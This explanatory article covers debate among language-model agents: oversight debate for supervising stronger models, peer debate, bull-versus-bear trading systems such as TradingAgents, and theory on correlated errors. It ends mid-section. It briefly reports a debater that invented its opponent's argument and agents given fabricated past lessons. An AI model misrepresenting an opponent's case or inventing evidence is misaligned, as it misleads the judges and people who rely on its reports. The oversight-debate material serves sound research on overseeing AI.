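# Adversarial debate between language model agents, and its limits when both sides share a model

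## What debate between language model agents is

Debate between language model agents is a procedure in which AI systems exchange arguments before a decision. In its adversarial form, one agent argues for a recommendation, another argues against it, and a judge reads both sides and decides. Trading systems often call the judge a manager or facilitator. The best-known version is in automated stock analysis, where a "bull" argues for buying a share and a "bear" argues against it. Researchers have also tried debate on fact-checking, medical diagnosis and software security. In most of these systems, every participant is a copy of the same model with different instructions, so how much the opponent can add is an open question.

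An AI system that recommends buying a share in a single answer will usually attach a memo with its reasons, such as rising revenue, improving margins and a large contract on the way. The reader has no easy way to tell which reasons are sound or what the memo leaves out. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters, split the memos into 77,272 financial claims and checked each claim against official sources. Those sources contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but each memo contained about 54 claims on average, and roughly four memos in ten had at least one that the company's filings contradicted.

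An opponent is supposed to look for that claim. Suppose the memo reports a 30% rise in revenue, and most of the rise came from buying a competitor. An agent told to recommend the share may well leave this out. The opponent, told to argue against buying the share, is meant to find the omission and tell the judge. The judge then has an objection to a particular claim and a case for the opposite conclusion, neither of which was in the memo.

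### One model in several roles

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The text it starts from is called the prompt. The program usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on each run. Each of these is called a sampled answer. An agent is a language model together with what a developer has added for a task: standing instructions, often a record of earlier steps, and sometimes tools such as a web search or access to company filings.

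The agents in a debate don't each need a separate model. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) creates its debaters with a few lines of text. One is told, "You are affirmative side. Please express your viewpoints." The other is told that it disagrees with the affirmative side's points and is asked for its reasons and an answer. A longer prompt describes a moderator that evaluates both answers at the end of each round. To run such a debate on one model, a developer sends it the affirmative prompt, adds the reply to the negative prompt and sends that, then sends the whole transcript preceded by the moderator's instructions.

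In one of Liang and colleagues' puzzles, a small circle rolls once around a fixed circle with three times its radius, and the model must work out how many times the small circle revolves. Reasoning step by step, the model divided one circumference by the other and answered three. When prompted to reflect, it confirmed that answer. In the debate, the negative side objected that the small circle also makes one full turn by travelling around the large one, and the judge settled on four, which is correct. The researchers call the failure of reflection "degeneration of thought": once a model has confidently given an answer, asking it to reconsider tends to produce the same answer again. An instruction to disagree steers the model away from that answer.

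Same-model debates, in which all agents are copies of one model, are the norm. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 designs and found that 81.5% of the designs used one model for all agents. Only 27.8% used mixed-model debates, in which the agents run on different models (the figures overlap because some studies tried both). In *TradingAgents*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe a trading system with a bull researcher, a bear researcher and a facilitator that selects the prevailing view. The sample configuration on Tauric Research's project page for *TradingAgents* has one setting for a "deep thinking" model and one for a "quick thinking" model, but no setting for running bull and bear on different models.

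### Three procedures with one name

Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. The term covers at least three procedures, which differ in who speaks, who decides and what counts as success.

| Procedure | Who speaks | Who decides | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight debate | Two AI agents, in the original design each free to choose its answer | A person, or a weaker model in that person's place | The judge reaches the right verdict on a question too hard to judge unaided |
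| Peer debate | Several agents, each starting from its own answer and free to revise it | The group, usually by vote | The group's final answer is correct |
| Assigned-side debate | Agents with instructions to defend opposing positions | A judge, usually another agent | The judge decides better than it would have without the opposition |

Oversight debate is the oldest form. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents receive a question, such as whether to interview a job candidate given her résumé and past work. Each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

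"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the idea with a choice of holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The choice now depends on whether the passport can arrive in time, and a judge who knew nothing about passports at the start can follow that point without hearing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

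The agents in this design choose what to argue and may even give the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to defend a falsehood. The debate is also a method of training. Once the agents have learned from many judged games, they can answer new questions without a debate. People tend to miss both features when they compare the design with a bull and a bear. The proposal depends on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as something to test.

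Peer debate had a different aim, to make ordinary answers more accurate. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question independently, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked it for an updated response. In their worked example, two agents must find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The other found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading that solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. It reached 595 after another round. This kind of debate has no judge, and the agents have no side to defend and are expected to end in agreement. Du and colleagues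 report that their agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts encouraging them to keep to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

Assigned-side debate took its familiar form in the same month, May 2023, when Liang and colleagues set an affirmative debater against a negative one. After each round, a judge checks whether the debate has produced a solution. If it has not, the debate continues up to a limit, after which the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. Later designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues fix the positions more firmly. In one, a prosecution and a defence argue over whether a news item is fake. In another, one agent must call a summary faithful to its source while another must call it unfaithful. The bull and the bear also have positions fixed in this way.

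Assigning the agents fixed sides guarantees that one of them objects. But an agent that must oppose every purchase will oppose the good ones too, so the judge can learn only from the content of its argument, not from the fact that it objects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this problem by using a critic, an agent that examines a proposed answer and may either agree or disagree. If the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance, its disagreement is itself evidence.

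The types of debate overlap, and researchers classify them differently. Experimenters who study oversight debate often assign the sides, because they want to see whether a debater arguing for the truth beats one arguing for a falsehood. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) separates competitive debates, in which debaters with opposing positions try to convince a judge, from consensus-seeking ones. Bull-versus-bear systems and much oversight research both count as competitive under this division. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) divides debates by purpose, separating those that help a judge assess an answer from those that generate a better one. Whether a result about debate applies to a trading system therefore depends on the kind of debate studied. Results from agents that vote and are free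 to change their minds are weak evidence about a system in which a judge hears two advocates with fixed positions.

### Exposing a flaw and making a better decision

People want an opposing agent to list what is wrong with a recommendation and to make the final decision right more often. Listing the problems may not improve the decision.

Suppose the share really is worth buying. The bear finds that the memo presents the five-year value of a contract as a single year's revenue. The objection is correct, and fixing the error improves the memo, but the contract is too small to affect the case for buying. The judge sees one proven error from the bull and none from the bear, and decides against the purchase. The debate found a real flaw, but the judge would have made a better decision from the uncorrected memo.

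The opposite failure, in which a serious objection has no effect on the outcome, can be designed into the system. *FinDebate* (2025), a system for financial analysis, includes a Skeptic agent that is instructed to identify risks and strengthen the investment case without changing or contradicting the existing "Long/Short" recommendations (long is a bet that the price will rise, short a bet that it will fall). A client may learn something useful about risk from the result, but the Skeptic's instructions don't allow it to turn a "buy" into a "don't buy", however bad the risks are.

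An objection can also change the decision without revealing a real error. In a case from *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of debate structures in legal reasoning, a group of agents had the right answer after one round, but the whole group switched to the wrong one after an agent raised a spurious objection in the next. The agents had been told to criticise earlier answers, which the study links to "over-deliberation drift", in which extra rounds create unnecessary doubts.

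The amount of disagreement in a transcript is a poor guide to whether the models changed their positions. Qian ran committees of two and three models on 50 opinion questions and varied the tone of the instructions. Under friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement with the argument they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in more than 90% of comparisons. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the models should have changed their choices. It does show that a developer can use prompts to change how much the models disagree in their replies while their positions barely change.

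The result of a debate depends heavily on the judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision-makers, distinguishes two ways an advocate can outdo a rival. One is to raise a point the judge would otherwise have missed, which plausibly improves the decision. The other is to put the same points more convincingly, which makes the judge more likely to agree but no better informed. Even a new point does not help if the judge fails to check it. In two of the five pairings of debater and judge that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, and adding the critic did not improve the verdicts. In those pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, so the judge had little to gain from it.

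Experiments differ in which of the two aims they measure, finding flaws or improving the judge's decisions. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Testing whether critiques improve decisions requires comparing how often the judge is right with the critic and without it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes self-correction, which uses extra computation to improve the model's answer, from oversight, which leaves the model as it is and tries to help a human judge assess its output better.

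### What a debate has to beat

Researchers usually evaluate judged debate by comparing it with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer, no agent opposes it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. For example, an agent might argue to a manager that a stock will rise, with no agent arguing that it will fall. The comparison isolates what the opponent contributes, provided the setup is fair. If the consultant must defend answers it would not have given by itself, consultancy looks worse than it is, and debate looks better. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the consultant argue for its own answer. They still found that one-sided advocacy made judges more inclined to accept the answer, whether or not it was right.

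Researchers usually compare peer debate with a majority vote, which many papers call self-consistency. They sample several answers to the same question, with no exchange between the agents, and take the most common one. This comparison matters because debate uses a lot of computation. Three agents who each answer and then revise produce six answers, and some of the benefit may come just from asking more than once. Only a gain over a vote that uses a similar amount of computation is evidence that exchanging arguments helped.

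Voting and debate are both less useful when the agents get the same questions wrong. Suppose two agents each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about four questions. If both are wrong on 15, they share more mistakes than their accuracies alone would produce, and this excess is called error correlation. At the extreme, both are wrong on the same 20 questions, so whenever one agent needs correcting, the other is wrong too.

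Pairs of different models fall between these cases. Chen and colleagues had pairs of models look for mistakes in text written by another model. They calculated that a perfect referee, who always chose the right verdict when either model had it, would have removed between 18% and 77% of the errors made by the better model in each pair. Real judges are imperfect, so these figures are upper limits. Copies of a single model share their training and any gaps it left, but they don't always make the same mistakes. Du and colleagues found that copies of one model often proposed different answers to the same question. They also report cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote over the initial answers could not have done.

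## How a bull-versus-bear system reaches a recommendation

TradingAgents copies the departments of a trading firm. Analysts gather information, researchers argue over it, a trader proposes an order, and a risk team and a fund manager review it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of trading agents and related tools, and uses TradingAgents as one of three systems to illustrate its classification of the field.

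Suppose a user asks about Halden, a fictional maker of water pumps whose shares cost $40. Its revenue rose last year from $400 million to $520 million, and it has just won a five-year contract with a water utility.

### From analysts' reports to an order

Four analysts start the process. The fundamentals analyst reads financial statements, earnings reports and records of executives' trades in the company's shares. The sentiment analyst reads social media posts and scores that rate how favourable they are. The news analyst reads articles, government announcements and economic indicators, and the technical analyst looks for patterns in past prices and trading volumes. Each must write a short report with key figures and a recommendation.

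Halden's fundamentals report shows that $80 million of the $120 million rise in revenue came from buying a rival, and that the purchase doubled Halden's debt. Profit margins rose from 11% to 13%, and the shares cost 28 times annual earnings. According to the news report, the new contract is worth $150 million. The technical report shows an 18% rise in the share price over three months, and the sentiment report shows mostly favourable posts.

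The analysts add their reports to a shared record, where later agents look up what they need, and agents converse only during the debates. Xiao and colleagues chose the shared record because details can drop out or change with each retelling in a long conversation between agents.

An analyst can also omit details when it summarises its data. Xiao and colleagues published a log of the system assessing Apple on 19 November 2024. In the sentiment data, 15 November had a strongly positive score of 0.54, based on only two items. The analyst's report included the score but not the number of items. The bull then cited "spikes in positive sentiment" and the bear replied that sentiment was mixed, but neither pointed out how little data the spike was based on.

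The bull and the bear read the same four reports. The bull must argue for buying and the bear must set out the risks, and they take turns for *n* rounds. On Halden, the bull argues that sales and margins are rising, that the contract will add about $30 million a year, and that the rising price shows growing demand for the shares. The bear answers that revenue grew only 10% without the acquisition, that the extra debt would make a bad year worse, and that a price of 28 times earnings leaves little room for disappointing results.

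The bear could make its first point because the fundamentals report separated the two sources of growth. If the utility could cancel the contract after one year, but no analyst had looked up its terms, the bull would count all five years of revenue and the bear would have no grounds for objecting.

A facilitator then reads the debate, selects the prevailing view and adds it to the shared record. In the published code, this agent is called the "research manager" and writes an investment plan. For Halden, it sides with the bull and recommends buying, on the grounds that 10% growth with better margins is still healthy.

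The trader reads the plan and the analysts' reports, and must produce a decision with a size, a timing and written reasons. It proposes putting 4% of the portfolio into Halden at up to $41 a share, and selling if the price falls to $36. The trader has not always received the technical report. NewReleases' *TradingAgents v0.4.0*, a repost of the project's release notes, lists a change that supplies it so that the trader can base its entry and exit prices on actual price movements.

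Three risk agents read the order and the trader's reasons, then hold a second debate. The aggressive agent defends the 4% position. The conservative agent recommends waiting for Halden's next results because of the debt, and the neutral agent suggests buying half as much now. If the system bought at $40 and sold at $36, the portfolio would lose 0.4% with the larger position and 0.2% with the smaller one. The fund manager reads this discussion and reduces the order to a 2% position.

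The bull–bear debate therefore doesn't settle the outcome alone. The published code combines the risk debate's facilitator and the fund manager into one agent, now called the portfolio manager, which gives its own rating of the share. That rating can differ from the research manager's, so the bear can win the first debate without affecting the order.

The Apple log ends with a decision to buy. The fund manager accepted that the high valuation and the executives' share sales were valid concerns, but judged that Apple's strengths outweighed them. The first strength it listed was "consistent earnings growth", but the fundamentals report showed quarterly earnings per share 34% lower than a year before. The fall may have had an innocent explanation, such as a one-off charge, but neither the bear nor the conservative risk agent mentioned it, so no agent had to explain it.

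Xiao and colleagues counted 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls for each prediction. Because this takes so much computation, they limited the simulation behind their reported returns to three months.

### Which agents share a model

The bull and the bear run on the same model, so they share all their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The manager may share them too, depending on the configuration.

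The system has two model settings, "deep thinking" and "quick thinking", and both sides of the debate use the same one. Xiao and colleagues assign the deep model to the analysts, researchers and trader, and the quick model to jobs such as fetching data. Two adaptations of the code instead give the debaters the quick model and reserve the deep one for the managers. They are *Multi-agent trading simulation*, a tutorial from the software company Union.ai, and a developer's modified copy documented in mai0313's *Setup*.

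| Role | Setting in the original paper | Setting in both adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| Four analysts | Deep | Quick |
| Bull and bear | Deep | Quick |
| Research manager | Not specified | Deep |
| Trader | Deep | Quick |
| Three risk agents | Not specified | Quick |
| Fund or portfolio manager | Not specified | Deep |

The adaptations may differ from the official code in some details, but their agreement suggests they inherited this division from it. If so, the research manager normally runs on a different model from the debaters. According to the project page, Xiao and colleagues used o1-preview as the deep model and gpt-4o as the quick one in their experiments. The defaults in version 0.4.0 are gpt-5.6 and gpt-5.6-luna, according to NewReleases. Those two models belong to one family, so the manager may share many of the debaters' blind spots.

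A user can also set both options to the same model. The sample configuration on the project page uses gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, for both. Every agent, including the bull, the bear and both managers, then has the same weights.

### The affirmative, the negative and the judge

The debate in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* has the same basic structure, with an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge, but Liang and colleagues designed it to counter degeneration of thought, a model's tendency to stick to a confident answer when asked to reflect. To measure this tendency, they made models reflect or debate for five rounds and recorded by hand whether each reply disagreed with the one before. Models that reflected alone rarely disagreed with their previous replies.

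Liang and colleagues suggest three causes. The model may have learned a bias from its training data, it may resist changing its answer, and it receives no outside feedback. An opponent most directly addresses the lack of feedback, but an opponent that uses the same model may have learned the same bias.

Both sides read an opening instruction that they need not fully agree with each other, because the aim is to find the correct answer. The debate lasts at most three rounds, and the judge may end it sooner. Liang and colleagues turned off random sampling, so the debaters differed only because of their prompts and the transcript.

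The instruction to disagree produced different answers. In a test on ambiguous Chinese sentences, a score for how much the later translation differed from the first rose from 19.3 with reflection to 49.7 with debate. The error rate on the ambiguous phrases fell much less, from 29.0% to 24.8%. On 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 27.5% with reflection and 37.0% with debate. Debating an opponent that uses the same model can therefore help a model correct a wrong answer, but most of the errors remained.

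These results don't easily apply to the bull and the bear. The negative side opposes whatever answer the affirmative side gives, and can win by showing a better calculation. The bull and the bear have their conclusions before they read any reports, and no calculation can show that Halden is worth buying. The manager must instead weigh 10% growth against the debt and the price. Degeneration of thought also means failing to abandon an answer that the model reached by itself, and the bull did not reach its conclusion by itself.

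In a translation experiment, Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo for both debaters and the weaker Vicuna-13b as the judge, then swapped the models. Human raters gave the translations 3.47 out of 5 when the stronger model debated and 3.25 when it judged. The adapted TradingAgents code does the reverse, using the cheaper model for the debaters and the stronger one for the manager. That may still be sensible, since a manager has to weigh evidence and write a plan, whereas a translation judge mostly chooses between finished answers. But if the cheaper model misses an objection when arguing the bear's side, the manager has little chance to consider it.

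### Design choices that can change the outcome

Systems with a bull, a bear and a manager can run very different debates. Five design choices are especially relevant to the evidence on debate: the number of rounds, the speaking order, whether a debater may concede, whether the manager may choose "hold", and what the manager reads.

In the original description of TradingAgents, the facilitator determines the number of rounds. In *Multi-agent trading simulation*, the user sets it in advance, and the default is one. With one round, the bull speaks once, then the bear, and the manager decides. In a debate about Halden, the bear would point out that most of the revenue growth came from the acquisition, and the bull would have no chance to reply. TauricResearch's *Changelog* (2026) records a March 2026 fix for debates not running for the chosen number of rounds, so comparisons of longer and shorter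 debates on earlier versions may be unreliable.

More rounds of debate are not necessarily better. When Liang and colleagues forced every debate to end at a particular round, translation quality was highest after the first. It was higher still when the judge could choose when to stop, which favours letting the judge end a debate early over fixing the number of rounds.

Speaking order matters because a judge may favour whoever speaks first or last, regardless of the arguments. In both adaptations of TradingAgents, the bull opens, with no argument to answer yet. This caused a problem in the Apple log, where the bull's opening statement rebuts a "bear argument" about China and executives' share sales that the bear hasn't made. The bull can therefore choose a version of the objections that is easy to defeat. NewReleases lists a fix in version 0.4.0 that stops an opening debater from making up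 its opponent's argument.

A debater may be allowed to concede a point but not the conclusion. The bear assessing Apple, for example, admitted that the company's profitability was strong but still argued for caution. If it could also recommend buying, its opposition would itself be evidence against buying, as a critic's is. Liang and colleagues varied how strongly their prompts demanded disagreement. Some pressure to disagree improved the translations, but telling debaters to disagree on every point did not give the best results. They suspect that such debates become more about winning than about finding the right answer.

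A manager that cannot choose "hold" must turn even a weak preference into a verdict for one side. With that option, the Halden manager can decide that the debt and the underlying growth roughly balance, but it can also use "hold" to avoid a difficult decision. According to TauricResearch, both managers have used a five-step scale since April 2026: buy, overweight (owning more of a share than usual), hold, underweight (owning less) and sell. The trader has only buy, hold and sell.

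A recorded "hold" doesn't always mean the portfolio manager recommended holding. Before version 0.4.0, the software also recorded "hold" whenever it could not read the manager's rating. It now returns "review" instead, according to NewReleases. A count of "hold" decisions from an older version may therefore include unreadable ratings.

The last choice is whether the manager sees the evidence or only the arguments. Xiao and colleagues describe a facilitator that reviews the debate history. In the modified code shown in mai0313's *Research manager*, the manager also receives all four analysts' reports and lessons from earlier decisions. It can therefore check the bear's claim about Halden's 10% growth against the fundamentals report, and notice relevant figures that neither debater used. The lessons are less dependable. TauricResearch records a fault, corrected in April 2026, that gave invented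 lessons to agents with no past decisions. This manager also does not read the documents behind the reports, so it would not discover that the utility can cancel Halden's contract.

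## Theory of what a second copy of the same model can add

The bull and the bear run on the same model and read the same reports, so the bear is likely to miss some of what the bull missed. Statisticians worked out long ago how much a group gains from another member who tends to make the same mistakes, but their results describe members who answer separately. In a debate, agents also read each other's arguments. Some theorists who model this exchange prove that it adds nothing on average, while others prove that it can beat a vote, and these results seem to conflict.

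### Voters who make the same mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies when *n* voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For example, if three voters are each right 62% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If *p* is below one half, a larger jury does worse.

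Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version for questions with more than two possible answers, where the right answer only has to be more probable than any other. Their guarantee requires many votes when the right answer's lead is small. With four possible answers and a lead of 10 percentage points over the most probable wrong one, it applies only above 400 votes.

Random sampling makes the answers of a model's copies independent on any single question, but the chance of a correct answer varies from question to question, and it varies in the same way for every copy. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions, and each copy has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 20% chance on the other 40. One copy gets 62 right on average. A majority vote of three copies gets about 62.5, while three fully independent voters of the same overall accuracy would get about 68.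 A very large vote would get the 60 easier questions right and the other 40 wrong, which is two fewer correct answers than one copy averages.

The error correlation between two agents, written ρ (rho), equals the probability that both are right, minus *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents of equal accuracy that always fail on the same questions. In the example, two copies are both right on about 50 questions, compared with 38 if they were independent, and ρ comes to 0.5. The effective number of independent voters is then

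*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Three agents with ρ = 0.5 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 voters. Adding more copies never raises this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

Here, "count as" means only that the share of agents that are right varies as much from question to question as it would with 1.5 independent voters. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective number to set an upper bound on how often a vote among debating copies goes wrong. At 1.5 voters that bound is always above 100%, so it cannot predict how accurate a three-agent debate will be. The formula is more useful for seeing how fast extra copies lose their value. Debate can also raise the correlation, because the agents read each other's answers. In experiments reported in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three debating copies came to count as roughly one independent voter.

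A related result covers agents that estimate a number. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby showed in 1995 that if a group averages its estimates, the squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their diversity, which is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average. Suppose a share in Halden, the fictional pump maker, is really worth $42, and two agents put it at $44 and $36. Their squared errors are 4 and 36, with a mean of 20. Each estimate is $4 from the average of $40, so the diversity is 16. The average is $2 off, so its squared error is 4, which equals 20 − 16. If both agents had said $36, the diversity would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error.

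Making agents disagree is easy but may not make their average more accurate, although this result is often taken as a reason to do it. If the first agent raises its estimate from $44 to $52, diversity rises from 16 to 64, but the mean squared error also rises, from 20 to 68, and the average is still $2 off. Telling a bull to be more bullish can have this effect. The formula also doesn't apply to a manager who sides with the bull or the bear instead of averaging their estimates. When agents do pool their estimates, preserving disagreement can help. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* that an intervention to do this improved returns relative to risk.

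### The chance that both critics miss a flaw

A bear looks for flaws, and there the arithmetic is more encouraging, because one critic is enough to find a flaw. Suppose each of two critics misses a given flaw with probability *q* = 0.4. The probability that both miss it is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the chance that two independent critics both miss the flaw, and the second is the extra chance due to shared blind spots. The total is 0.16 when ρ = 0 and 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.328 when ρ = 0.7.

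If the first critic misses 40 of 100 flaws, an equally accurate and independent second critic finds 24 of those 40, while one whose misses correlate at 0.7 with the first's finds about seven. Seven extra flaws may still justify the cost of a second critic, but a weaker critic that misses half of all flaws, independently of the first, would find 20 of the 40. A developer choosing between a second copy of the best model and a weaker model from another company therefore needs to know how strongly each one's misses correlate with the first critic's, as well as how accurate each is.

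The calculation assumes that the critics could find the flaw from what they read, but they could not have found the utility's right to cancel Halden's contract that way. It also leaves out the mistaken objections that a second critic raises. The 24 extra flaws help only if the judge can tell valid objections from mistaken ones.

### What happens when agents read each other's answers

Choi and colleagues ask what exchanging answers adds in a peer debate between copies of the same model. In their model of debate, each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer. An agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and the agent gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the agent reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

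If three copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, each copy's belief in the right answer is 0.6. After one round, each copy's total weight is 8, and its belief in the right answer depends on how many of the three answers happened to be right.

| Right answers in the round | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.75 |
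| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |

The average of these beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, the belief the copies started with. Some debates move the copies towards the right answer and others move them away from it, and on average these changes cancel out. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the correct answer is a martingale over any number of rounds if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read each other meet that condition.

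The exchange can even make the vote slightly less accurate. A majority of the three copies is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.2% after it, because all three copies have moved in the same direction and their votes carry less separate information.

The result depends on how the agents update, and a real debate can differ from that in several ways. Most importantly, agents in the theoretical model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a wrong answer adds as much weight as a right one, however bad the argument for it. But in the debate about the gems, one agent could follow the other's working and see where its own had gone wrong.

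Liu and colleagues add this to the model as "private critique". After reading the others, each agent assigns some extra weight according to its own assessment of the arguments. Let δ (delta) be the weight that the critique is expected to give the right answer, minus what the right answer would get if the critique simply followed the agent's current belief. Then the expected belief after a round is

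*p* + δ / (*S* + *C*),

where *p* is the belief before the round, *S* the total weight before it and *C* the weight that the round adds. Suppose the three copies each have 2 units of critique to assign and on average give 80% of it to the right answer. That is 1.6 units, compared with 1.2 if they followed their belief of 0.6, so δ = 0.4. With *S* = 5 and *C* = 5, belief rises from 0.6 to 0.64. If they gave the right answer only half of the critique, belief would fall to 0.58.

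Even a dependable critique has diminishing returns. If δ stays at 0.4, the gain is 4 points in the first round, 2.7 in the second and 2 in the third, because each new argument is added to a larger number of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that these diminishing returns and rising correlation together explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

Their theorem doesn't show that any particular model has a positive δ. They suppose that training can produce one, and some of their evidence supports this. After the researchers trained their largest model on its own conflicting answers, one round of debate beat the initial vote by 4.9 points on average, but after ordinary training, debate scored 0.6 points below the vote.

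A group of different models breaks another of the assumptions, since an agent's belief no longer equals the average of what it reads, but that alone doesn't produce a gain. Suppose one agent believes the right answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4, and each has a total weight of 5. After they read each other's answers, their expected beliefs are 0.74 and 0.46, so the average is still 0.6. The average rises only if something gives right answers more weight or makes them last longer. If the better agent's belief had twice the weight, for example, the average would reach 0.61. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which an agent that reached the right answer could not abandon it. Accuracy rose sharply, but the method requires knowing the right answer in advance.

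Measurements only partly fit the theorem. Choi and colleagues describe their agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, which was true on most of their tests. But on formal logic, copies of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49% to 40%, and on arithmetic, copies of Llama3.1-8B rose from 63% to 70% after one exchange. *When Debate Helps* (2026) similarly reports that, under the same procedure, Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained persistently. Whether debate is neutral seems to depend on the model and the task, as it would if δ varied across models and tasks.

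*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves a more favourable theorem from different assumptions. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), the theorem shows that debate can beat the initial majority vote if the correct answer is present at the start and some further conditions hold. The two theorems are compatible because Hu, Tan and colleagues assume that agents infer an underlying idea from each other's replies instead of counting answers. Together, the theorems imply that debate helps if agents find right answers more convincing than wrong ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

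A debate between a bull and a bear does not fit Choi and colleagues' model. The bull does not change its conclusion after reading the bear's argument, and a manager who counted answers would always find one on each side. Anything the manager gains from the debate has to come from assessing the arguments, which the martingale theorem leaves out.

### How copies reinforce a shared misconception

Agents that do read the arguments can still mislead each other. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) treats a language model as first inferring a "concept", the idea behind a question, and then answering based on it. In a debate, the weight an agent gives a concept depends on its own inclination, given the question, and on a pull from the other agents, which *Remember and Reweight* (2026) calls "peer skew". This pull is the product of the probabilities that each reply would have if the concept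 were the right one.

In the rolling circle puzzle, one concept is to divide the circumferences, which gives three. Another is to count the extra turn as well, which gives the correct answer, four. Suppose a model favours the wrong concept by 2 to 1, and each reply is three times as probable under the concept it expresses as under the other. After an agent reads two replies of "three" and one of "four", its odds for the wrong concept rise to 2 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 6 to 1. If all three replies are "three", the odds rise to 54 to 1. The agent becomes far more confident without learning anything about circles, because the multiplication treats the replies as independent evidence even though copies with the same bias wrote all of them.

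Estornell and Liu prove three results about such debates. As the number of identical copies grows, the chance that another round changes the group's most probable concept approaches zero. As the number of similar replies grows, they outweigh both the other replies and the question. The group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. They define a model as having a misconception when it rates a wrong concept as a better fit than the true one for more than half of the questions that the true one generates.

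The first result is about debates getting stuck, which does no harm when the copies start with the right idea. The first two also describe what happens as the number of debaters grows very large, while a bull-versus-bear system has only two. All three assume that once an agent has settled on a concept, the wording of the question and of the other replies no longer affects its answer. This assumption largely rules out corrections in which an agent keeps its method but notices an arithmetic error.

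The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests a remedy. Estornell and Liu propose passing on only the replies that differ most from each other, and prove that this makes a wrong consensus less likely when at least half of the agents share a misconception. But this can only select from replies the agents have already given, so it cannot help if every copy answers "three". *Breaking the Martingale Curse* also attributes debate's failure to beat a vote to shared errors, and adds a step in which agents make forecasts, intended to move the group towards the truth. Shared errors are not the whole explanation, however. In Choi and colleagues' model, the copies answer each question independently, and debate still adds nothing because the copies give right and wrong answers equal weight.

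### What a different prompt can draw out

Assigning an opponent avoids one of these problems, because the bear cannot agree with the bull. It is still unclear what the bear can tell a manager that the manager's own model did not already contain.

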